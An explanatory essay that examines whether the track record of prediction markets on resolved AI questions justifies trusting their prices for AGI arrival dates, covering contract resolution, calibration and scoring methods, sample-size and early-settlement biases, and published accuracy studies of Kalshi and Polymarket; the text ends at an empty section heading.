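# Resolved AI prediction markets as a test of AGI-date prices

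## Prediction-market prices and the argument from past accuracy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A contract usually pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, and people commonly read its price in cents as the event's probability in per cent. Several of these markets sell contracts on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means an AI system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. The contracts with distant deadlines have years left to run, so nobody can yet check their prices against the outcome. But the same markets have already paid out on many nearer AI events, such as olympiad medals, benchmark scores and robotaxi launches, and a good record on those seems like a reason to trust the AGI dates too. That inference depends on four assumptions that are easy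 to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to know what the contracts pay for and who decides whether the event happened.

### What a price is

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) is a contract that expires at the end of December 2026. At one point, a Yes share cost 14 cents. It would pay $1 if OpenAI made the announcement in time and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of the announcement at 20% should buy Yes, because the share is worth 20 cents to them. Someone who puts it at 10% should buy No at about 86 cents, because a No share is worth 90 cents to them. Purchases of Yes push the price up and purchases of No push it down until the money on the two sides balances. The argument for reading 14 cents as a 14% chance is that if the price were plainly wrong, somebody could profit by correcting it.

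Reading a price as a probability is an approximation. A rich trader moves the price more than a poor one with the same opinion. Traders can also sell before the contract resolves, so someone may buy Yes at 14 cents only because they expect others to pay 20 cents next month.

The displayed price also differs from the price a buyer pays. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the bracket from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion showed 65.5%, while Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7, and the displayed percentage is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. The bracket from $2.00 trillion to $2.25 trillion showed 7%, but Yes cost 11.1 cents. When few people trade, such gaps can be as large as the probability itself.

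### Four venues and how they settle outcomes

Traders bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest prediction markets according to the technology news site The Information. Kalshi is a US exchange and certifies its rules to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, grew offshore, and now directs US traders to a separate site.

Manifold uses a play currency called mana. According to the research group AI Impacts, users can buy or earn mana but cannot cash it out. Metaculus has no trading, although people quote its "community prediction" alongside market prices. The site produces that number by combining users' forecasts, giving some users more weight than others, and uses a scoring rule to reward accurate forecasts.

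Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. At Kalshi, a staff member compares the facts with the contract's written resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, describes a Kalshi contract on the size of the television audience for the 2025 Oscars, which was to settle once a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number, so people who had bet on the correct one lost.

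Polymarket lets outsiders decide how its contracts resolve. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists approved proposers for Polymarket's OpenAI contract and gives the arbiter as the "optimistic oracle" of UMA, a cryptocurrency project. A proposer submits an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it (hence "optimistic"). A dispute can go to a vote among holders of the UMA token, who stake tokens on an answer. The losing side forfeits tokens to the winning side.

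Each voter therefore wants to vote the way the others will. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick. The true answer is the natural choice, because everyone can expect everyone else to look for it. Token holders also have a reason to vote for it because the token loses value if people stop trusting the votes.

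Astral Codex Ten judges that this usually works and finds one real failure among the disputes it reviews. In March 2025, holders of Yes contracts on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States pushed for a ruling while Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few voters were paying attention. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then saw that the vote was heading towards Yes and changed its recommendation to match, and the vote closed at 99% Yes.

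More often the problem is the wording. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and the token voters changed sides several times over whether one style of jacket counted before they settled on No. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket's contract on an invasion resolved to No because its rules required an attempt to take control of territory. Whether something counts as "AGI" is unlikely to be easier to decide than whether it counts as a "suit" or an "invasion".

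The user who writes a question on Manifold normally resolves it, which becomes a problem if that user leaves. The creator of a series of AGI contracts, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account, and traders had to discuss what should happen to the series. One proposal was to make it follow another Manifold market, which has its own definition of AGI. On Metaculus, staff resolve the questions.

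### The open contracts on AGI dates

Kalshi has two AGI contracts with deadlines after 2026, and the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare offers both to its users. The broader one pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, and its rules include no test of what the system can do. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not count. The company can be public or private, but at least two of the listed news sources must have covered its finances or profile, a requirement that many start-ups could meet.

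Around June 2026, the Yes price on this contract was 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply a 7% chance of an announcement in 2029 and only a 2% chance in 2030. Either traders thought that a company willing to make the claim would have done so by 2030, or hardly anyone was trading the 2031 deadline.

The narrower contract covers only OpenAI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, with OpenAI as the source. Around April 2026, the price was 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030. An OpenAI announcement with the right wording would also satisfy the broader contract, so the broader contract's price should be higher. The 27-point gap for 2030 reflects both two months of news and the chance that another firm makes the claim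 and OpenAI does not.

Solflare shows no trading volume for either contract. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had drawn $68,600 in total when its price was 14 cents. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Polymarket question about how often Elon Musk would post in one week drew ten times as much. Late in 2025, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model. This suggests that people bet a lot of money on AI, but little of it on AGI.

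Manifold's long-dated market, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that could pass a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test. Judges in such a test question a machine and human participants by text and try in good faith to identify the machine. The criteria are still a draft, and traders in the comments doubt that anyone has planned a suitable test. One cites an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Others reply that those conversations lasted five minutes, while the market's criteria call for hours of questioning.

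By about May 2026, about 1,100 people had traded 1.1 million mana in this market, and it showed an expected year of 2046 for AGI. That year is a mean, which is easy to mistake for the median. Earlier, when the headline year was 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The Information described Manifold's traders as giving even odds of AGI before or after 2036, but if that year came from this market's headline, it was also a mean.

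The 2046 figure is also doubtful because Manifold's *AGI When?* still showed 2036 two months earlier, in about March 2026. According to its traders, the market counts every arrival after 2048 as 2049. If the probability on earlier years centred on 2030, the share on 2049 would have had to rise from about 32% to about 84% to produce a mean of 2046. A swing of that size seems more likely to come from a few large play-money trades or a display fault than from a change in general opinion, so the figure deserves little weight.

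Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on MMLU (exam questions across many academic subjects) and solve 90% of the APPS programming problems on the first attempt. In early 2025, the community's median date was mid-2030, and half of the individual forecasts fell between December 2026 and March 2039.

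| Question | Venue | What counts as AGI | Latest figure | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | A company's explicit claim to have achieved it | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (about June 2026) | Not shown by Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | OpenAI's statement that it has attained it | 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (about April 2026) | Not shown by Solflare |
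| *AGI When?* | Manifold | Ability to pass a long adversarial Turing test | Mean year 2046 (about May 2026) | 1.1 million mana |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | Turing test, robotics task and two benchmarks, all in one system | Median mid-2030 (early 2025) | No trading |

All of these figures predate September 2026, when a case arose that was hard to settle under the Kalshi wording. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

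Huang's declaration does not fit the any-company rule, which requires a company to announce its own achievement. Brockman's remark comes closer, but an executive's personal belief, stated in a press briefing, is not obviously an official announcement. The OpenAI contract's one-sentence rule is even less clear on this point. Readers who agree on all the facts about Astra could therefore still disagree about the payout.

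### From past accuracy to AGI dates

The Information suggested that bets on AI may hold clues to what close followers of the field expect, the timing of AGI included. Astral Codex Ten is bolder about a Polymarket contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power: the several thousand people with $6 million in it had probably reached the most accurate probability that existing knowledge allowed. To extend that confidence to AGI dates on the strength of the markets' record with AI questions, one needs four premises:

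1. Prices on settled AI questions matched outcomes.
2. There are enough independent cases to show it.
3. Those questions resemble AGI-date contracts in what decides them.
4. A long-dated price means the same thing as a short-dated one.

The conclusion is that AGI-date prices deserve similar trust. This applies only to the contracts as written, so Kalshi's 71% could be an excellent forecast of corporate announcements but still a poor guide to when machines will match people. If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports trusting the prices, though they could still be accurate.

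Premise 1 would fail if, for instance, half of the AI events priced at 20 cents went on to happen. It could also appear to fail for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Polymarket traders rightly gave almost no chance to a Russian capture of the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the contract settled, someone at the institute whose maps determined the outcome made an unapproved edit that showed the town as captured, and Polymarket paid out on Yes. A table of prices and payouts would count this as a large forecasting error.

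Many accurate prices can depend on very few events. The Anthropic page offers seven valuation brackets, and one share sale decides them all. A trader quoted in Astral Codex Ten says Kalshi is very efficient at getting approval for batches of near-identical markets with small changes in the numbers. Premise 2 fails if the settled AI contracts depend on so few separate events that luck could explain why their prices were accurate.

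The third premise concerns what traders had to predict. A benchmark contract depends on a score and a medal contract on a jury's marks, but both Kalshi AGI contracts depend on what a company chooses to say. Companies can make such choices on a whim. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a string of words because a prediction market was taking bets on which ones the company would use. If the settled questions rewarded skill at reading technical trends or early knowledge of a company's plans, and AGI dates depend on definitions and public relations years from now, then the two kinds of question are not alike.

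Premise 4 would fail if delay itself distorts prices. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a founder of Manifold conceded that long-horizon markets can be inaccurate because it is not worth locking up money for ten years. The founder thought loans to traders might help, but Manifold had not yet decided whether to make them a priority. A trader who is sure that a price for 2030 is wrong may therefore not trade on it, leaving the price without the correction that justifies reading cents as a percentage probability.

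## What calibration is and how much evidence it takes to show it

Premise 1 is that prices on settled AI questions matched outcomes, and a single contract can hardly ever show this. If a 30-cent contract pays out, the price may have been too low, or the less likely outcome may have happened. Telling which requires a group of contracts. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, under which a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 30% of 30-cent contracts should pay out, about 80% of 80-cent contracts, and so on.

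The usual check of calibration sorts contracts into price bands and compares the average price in each band with the share of contracts that paid out. The choice of bands can change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) ran this check on one season of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different results with nine, ten and eleven bands. They propose an algorithm that merges neighbouring bands until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises, so the analyst has no choices to make.

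### Scoring rules

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred of those forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true instead of one in ten, but those forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

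Scoring rules reward both qualities at once. Let *p* be the price as a fraction of a dollar, and let *y* be 1 if the contract pays Yes and 0 if it pays No. Then:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Logarithmic score = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Analysts average the Brier score and the logarithmic score over all questions, and lower is better for both. A 30-cent contract has a Brier score of 0.49 if it pays and 0.09 if it does not. Its logarithmic scores are 1.20 and 0.36. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a 1-cent contract pays, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its logarithmic score is 4.6 and would grow without limit as the price approached zero.

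Under either rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the true chance is *q*, the average Brier score for a forecast of *p* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term penalizes error in the forecast and is zero when *p* equals *q*. The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and it depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

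Brier averages from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about 5% events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and appears to be better.

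Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into parts that make this visible:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the overall frequency of Yes on every question. Discrimination is the improvement from telling likely events from unlikely ones, and miscalibration is the penalty for giving them the wrong probabilities. In the conclave, uncertainty is 0.0099, which is also the flat 1% forecast's score. For the informed forecast, miscalibration adds 0.0005 to that and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, giving a better (lower) score of 0.0085.

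### The recalibration equation

A Brier score does not show in which direction prices are wrong. For that, analysts fit an equation to prices and outcomes:

logit P(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

The logit of a probability *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. It is zero at 50%, +0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the price equals the probability.

The intercept *a* measures a general lean towards Yes or No. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 1, 50-cent contracts pay only 38% of the time and 20-cent contracts 13%, so buyers of Yes overpay at every price. This matters for AI questions because most of them ask whether some advance will happen, and traders who are too excited about AI would produce a negative *a*.

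A recalibration slope *b* above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes. With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of zero, the probability is about 83%. With a slope of 0.7 and the same intercept, it would be about 64%.

Small samples leave the slope very uncertain. For 40 independent, perfectly calibrated contracts with prices spread evenly from 0 to 100 cents, the fitted slope has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of about 0.34, so results between roughly 0.3 and 1.7 would be unremarkable. Medical researchers have the same problem. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 pregnancies, 23 of them with the disease, and estimated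 a slope of 0.56 with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.09. That range includes both severe overconfidence and a perfect slope of 1.

### How many independent cases there are

Suppose a venue has settled 40 independent contracts that all traded at 30 cents. If the price was right, about 12 should have paid out. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, so any share from 16% to 44% is within two standard errors of 30%. A sample of this size could reveal the mispricing if 30-cent events actually happened 60% of the time, but could easily fail to reveal it if they happened 40% of the time.

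Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that the 40 contracts come in four clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two in a cluster. Concretely, once one contract in a cluster pays, the chance that any particular other one pays rises from 30% to 65%. The effective number of independent cases is then

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = 40 / [1 + 9 × 0.5] ≈ 7

where *n* is the number of contracts, *m* the cluster size and ρ the correlation. The standard error rises to about 17 points. Almost any result from no payouts at all to more than 60% would then be compatible with a correct price of 30 cents.

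Listing more contracts on the same events adds little evidence. At this correlation, one cluster provides no more evidence than two independent cases, however many contracts it contains, so four clusters provide no more than eight cases would. To get the error back down to 7 points, the venue would need 220 contracts in 22 clusters.

AI contracts cluster because a single model release can settle many of them. The same launch may decide whether a company ships by June, whether any model passes 50%, 60% or 70% on a benchmark, and which company tops a leaderboard at the end of the month. Releases are also linked to one another, since they all depend on how fast the field is moving.

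*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, by Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the think tank Rethink Priorities, covers 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The community's forecasts implied about 17 Yes outcomes, and 11 occurred. If the questions were independent, a total that low had a probability of only 2.5%. Dillon did not trust that figure, because a general slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions together. He was right to be cautious, since a correlation of 0.05 between every pair would roughly triple the variance and raise the probability to around 12%.

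Paleka and colleagues show how a shared cause can make a reckless forecaster look skilled. Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who treated one result as certain had about an even chance of scoring very well on all of them. Similarly, traders who assume rapid AI progress will look good on a whole year's contracts if progress happens to be fast that year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event determines their results.

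Large datasets have this problem too. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, test calibration on Polymarket data using only one price per market per day, and they still cluster the prices by market. Le's dataset contains 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. When Le accounts for trades on the same event sharing an outcome, the standard errors are about 50 times as large as when every trade is treated as independent.

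Far fewer AI questions have resolved. Analysts at Metaculus found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI on their site, with an average Brier score of 0.207. They then simulated outcomes assuming every forecast probability was correct, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The actual score was therefore no evidence of bad calibration, though it was not strong evidence of good calibration either. The simulation also assumed that the questions were independent.

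### Contracts that settle early

A deadline contract can settle Yes on any day up to the deadline but can settle No only at the deadline. A record that counts only contracts that have already settled is therefore biased toward Yes.

Imagine 100 contracts that opened at the start of 2022, each on a different event with a deadline at the end of 2029. Each event has a true chance of 40%, spread evenly over the eight years, and every contract opened at the correct price of 40 cents. On average, five contracts pay out each year.

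| End of | Settled Yes | Settled No | Still open | Yes share of settled contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 2026 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100% |
| 2028 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 100% |
| 2029 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |

At the end of 2026, an analyst who looked only at settled contracts would conclude that 40-cent events always happen. In practice the error is harder to spot, because these contracts are mixed with others. For example, the record might also include 100 equally well-priced 40-cent contracts that all fell due by the end of 2026, of which 40 paid Yes and 60 paid No. Together with the 25 contracts that settled Yes early, that makes 65 Yes outcomes among 125 settled contracts, or 52%, so perfect prices look 12 points too low.

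Lehmann demonstrated the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. The forecasts looked too low at every date before the last deadline passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after the data was collected, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 raised the measured frequency of Yes across the whole set by 1.47 percentage points.

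The remedy is to pick a date and score all the contracts, and only those, with deadlines on or before it. A contract that paid in 2023 counts if its deadline was in 2025, but one that paid in 2024 with a 2029 deadline has to wait, even though its outcome is known. In the example above, none of the 100 contracts would count until the end of 2029. Treating the 75 open ones as No would also be wrong, because 15 of them will still pay.

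There is no need to wait for the final deadline if forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates. In the example, a correct price for "by the end of 2026" would have been 25 cents, and 25 of the 100 events had happened by then. Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts in this form. Kalshi's AGI contracts come close to it because they have a series of yearly deadlines.

Dillon's data shows how much the correction can matter for AI. Looking only at resolved questions suggests that AI moved faster than forecasters expected, but including the open ones suggests that, if anything, they expected too much. Of 41 Metaculus questions asking when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. The community had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and its forecasts implied that about six or more of those 11 would, but only four did. The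 sample is tiny, and commenters thought that one of the open questions should already have resolved.

Sorting contracts by how long they took to settle reintroduces the same bias. In the example, all the contracts that lasted under a year resolved Yes, and nearly all those that ran the full eight years resolved No. An analyst could mistake this for a difference between short-term and long-term forecasting. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cautions against this kind of grouping for events without a fixed date.

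### When to read the price

A contract has thousands of prices during its life, and the analyst has to choose one to score. Suppose a contract opens at 40 cents, reaches 60 halfway through, trades at 95 on the last day and pays Yes. Its Brier score is 0.36, 0.16 or 0.0025, depending on which price is used. The difference can be much smaller between prices taken shortly before the event. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contracts on NBA games in the 2026 season had an average Brier score of 0.2047 a day before the game and 0.1999 an hour before.

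Last-day prices may not be forecasts, because trading often continues after the outcome is public, while the venue waits to settle. *Election eve methodology* compared final prices with prices from before the outcome was known, across 23,776 political markets. The average calibration error was 0.006 with the final prices and 0.013 with the earlier ones. Prices on a benchmark contract have the same problem once the company has published its score.

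If the midpoint means halfway between opening and settlement, nobody could have identified it at the time, because nobody knew when the contract would settle. Dillon avoided this problem by reading each forecast a quarter of the way from the question's opening to its closing date.

Averaging the price over a contract's life causes a different error, as a commenter explains in the LessWrong discussion *Prediction markets are consistently underconfident*. Suppose a coin is tossed halfway through the life of a market on whether it will land heads. The price is 50% before the toss and 100% or 0% after it, so it averages 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails. Markets that average 75% therefore always resolve yes, which makes them look very underconfident even though the price was right at every moment. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the forecast at each moment and then averaging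 the scores.

The AGI-date prices people quote have years to run, so the relevant evidence is how well a venue's prices do long before a market resolves. A venue can score very well on last-day prices and still score poorly on prices from years earlier.

### Which contracts enter the record

A venue can improve its average Brier score by listing easier questions, without forecasting any better. Twenty difficult AI contracts that average 0.24 are barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Add 80 near-certain contracts that average 0.01, and the combined score is 0.056. This can happen unintentionally. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets, cautions that Polymarket lists questions it expects to attract trading, and that these may be easier to forecast than most.

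One batch of similar questions can also dominate a sample. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, early prices were about 8 points too high on average. The author suspected that much of this came from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved Yes. The study also left out every market that lasted less than a week, which removed those that resolved Yes within days and made the rest look overpriced. After a reader objected to filters that relied on later information, the author tried to use scheduled closing dates instead, but found that Manifold overwrites them when a market resolves early. The author then decided to withdraw the post, so the 8-point estimate deserves little weight.

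Voided contracts usually disappear from the data. Suppose 50 contracts trade at 40 cents, and 20 of the events clearly happen. The venue voids ten of the other 30 contracts because their wording is too vague to settle. The data then contain 20 payouts from 40 contracts, or 50%, although a strict reading of the rules would have given 40%, the same as the price. Vaguely worded contracts are the most likely to go missing, and they are also the most similar to a contract on "AGI".

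Wrong rulings distort measured calibration most when prices are low. If events with a true chance of 1% trade at 1 cent, and a venue mistakenly pays Yes on 2% of the contracts that should settle No, about 3% of the contracts will pay Yes. The price then appears to be a third of what it should be, and it receives a heavy penalty under the logarithmic score.

Some contracts fall due and nobody settles them. After Dillon published the Metaculus analysis, the person who wrote many of the unresolved questions got in touch and said they intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, they had not done so. Scoring every contract that fell due by a given date therefore means settling the neglected ones too, or at least reporting how many there are.

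## Measured accuracy of the venues, overall and on AI questions

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were on the correct side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time a month before resolution. That test is easy to pass because most of the events people bet on never happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of the Yes/No markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 had resolved No. A site that priced every one of them at 1 cent would have been right 74% of the time by the same measure.

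Fan and colleagues instead studied events that did happen, including 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts, such as military strikes. They dated each by its first public report. A day before that report, the price was on the correct side of 50 cents for only 56% of them. For 51 interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance, the figure was 100%. Like a military strike, an AGI announcement has no scheduled date.

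The 56% figure does not show that prices were badly calibrated, because it covers only events that happened. Even when prices are well calibrated, 20% of events that trade at 20 cents happen, and a sample like this one will contain many of them. A test of calibration also has to include the events that did not happen.

### Calibration by subject and horizon

Le tested calibration on both Kalshi and Polymarket. The data run through the end of 2025 and include 64.7 million trades on 210,608 Kalshi contracts and 288.7 million trades on about 218,000 Polymarket contracts. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time to closing and trade size, and fitted the recalibration equation to each group. Le excluded trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so the results don't cover extreme longshots.

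These are Le's Kalshi slopes at five of the nine horizons. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%.

| Subject | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
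| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Prices are mostly close to calibrated in the last hours but too close to 50% a month or more ahead. Across all 216 groups, the average calibration slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. This may be because traders do not want to tie up money for long. Politics is the exception, with prices too close to 50% at almost every horizon.

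Political contracts also show that a Brier score does not measure calibration alone. They had the best average Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, against 0.185 for sports. But political prices differed from the true frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 for sports prices. Political contracts still had a good Brier score because their prices separated likely events from unlikely ones.

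Le's six subjects don't include AI or technology. They cover all 210,608 Kalshi contracts, so any AI contracts are counted under one of them and have no slope of their own. Le classified Polymarket markets by the words in their titles and put technology launches in "Other", which holds 42.5% of the markets and also includes celebrity events and meme markets.

The same price implies a different probability depending on which subject's slope is applied. For a contract trading at 20 cents with more than a month until it closes, the logit of the price is −1.39. If the intercept is ignored, multiplying by the politics slope of 1.73 gives −2.40, or a probability of about 8%. Multiplying by the entertainment slope of 0.96 gives −1.33, or about 21%. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2028 stood at 26%. The politics slope would adjust that to 14% and the entertainment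 slope to 27%.

Nobody has measured which slope fits an AGI announcement, a corporate event with some of the drama of politics and some of the publicity of entertainment. The intercept adds uncertainty because it averages about zero for politics but −0.16 for entertainment. Including the entertainment average would lower the 21% to 18%.

The slope also varies by venue, even within a subject. For politics beyond one month, Le's slope is 1.73 on Kalshi but only 1.08 on Polymarket, where a 20-cent price would imply a probability of 18%. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, puts the overall slope at 1.11, which also gives 18%. The thesis found that prices were too close to 50% in every subject, and more so at longer horizons. When it allowed for related markets sharing an event, the results for two of the horizon bands were no longer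 statistically significant.

Le's results probably can't give a reliable slope for AI. Le fitted a model that estimates each group's slope from its subject, horizon and trade size. The model accounts for 87% of the variation between groups, though Le estimates that about half of that variation is noise. It predicted single groups fairly well when Le left them out of the fit, but it predicted poorly when Le left out a whole subject, and the fit never included AI as a subject.

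The longest horizon, "over one month," is also a problem because it combines prices from five weeks before closing with prices from two years before. Le's Kalshi trades run from July 2021 to December 2025, so no price can have been tested more than four and a half years ahead. In mid-2026, Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2031 was at the edge of that range.

### Whether an event happens and when

People consult AGI-date contracts mainly to learn when AGI will come, but prices may predict when something will happen less accurately than whether it will. Fan and colleagues tested this on geopolitical questions that Polymarket had listed with several deadlines. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, contracts on a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, by 31 March at 63 cents and by 31 December at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but if it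 came, they gave it only about a 27% chance (20/75) of coming within the week.

Fan and colleagues treated each set of deadlines as one forecast of the event's date and split its logarithmic score into two parts. One part scores the probability that the event happens by the last deadline. The other scores how the forecast divides that probability among the earlier dates. To measure how much information the prices contained about timing, they compared the prices with a forecast that had the same overall probability but assumed an equal chance of the event on every remaining day. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing.

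Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement by any company can be read the same way. They were 64% for before 2029 and 73% for before 2031, which implies an 88% chance that an announcement made before 2031 would come before 2029. Fan and colleagues found prices least informative about probabilities of this kind, but their evidence comes only from conflicts, and AI companies may give more warning than armies do.

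### Longshots on Kalshi and Polymarket

Many AI contracts trade at a few cents, where small errors in probability mean large losses for buyers. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts with at least $1,000 of trading in markets open for at least a day. For each contract, they recorded the last price and the prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before that.

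People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2% of the time. People who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Across all prices, traders who accepted someone else's offer lost 31% on average, and traders who posted offers lost 10%.

These results don't cover long horizons or report AI as a separate category. They also differ from Le's on politics, where Bürgi and colleagues found one of the weakest biases and Le found the strongest. The two studies weight prices differently. Le's slopes give more weight to larger trades, and on Kalshi, prices erred furthest toward 50 cents in large political trades. Bürgi and colleagues count each daily price once, and about two-thirds of their prices are within about 10 cents of zero or a dollar.

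*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) comes closest to reporting a result for AI. It uses 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026 and reports results for a "Tech" category with 3,656 resolved markets. That category is broader than AI and accounts for only 1.1% of the money spent in the data.

In Tech, purchases below 10 cents lost 18.9% of the money spent on them. At that rate, contracts bought at 5 cents would have paid out about 4% of the time, about one percentage point less often than the price implied. That is a heavy loss for a buyer but a small error for someone who only wants a rough probability. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 42% to a gain of 4%, so the true average could be zero. When every market counts equally, regardless of how much money it attracted, the loss is 20.7% and the interval excludes zero. Purchases at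 90 cents or more earned about 0.8% by either method.

Related markets make even these figures hard to interpret. Across all subjects, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets on longshots lost 6.3% when each market counted equally. When they grouped markets by event and counted each event equally, those bets gained 4.1%. The bias was concentrated in events with many markets. The traded markets in Tech belong to about 1,000 events, with an average of four markets per event, and one event had 47.

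A cheap longshot can be either a Yes or a No. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. This mistake seems likely in contracts on whether a dramatic AI announcement will come by a near deadline.

### AI markets on Manifold

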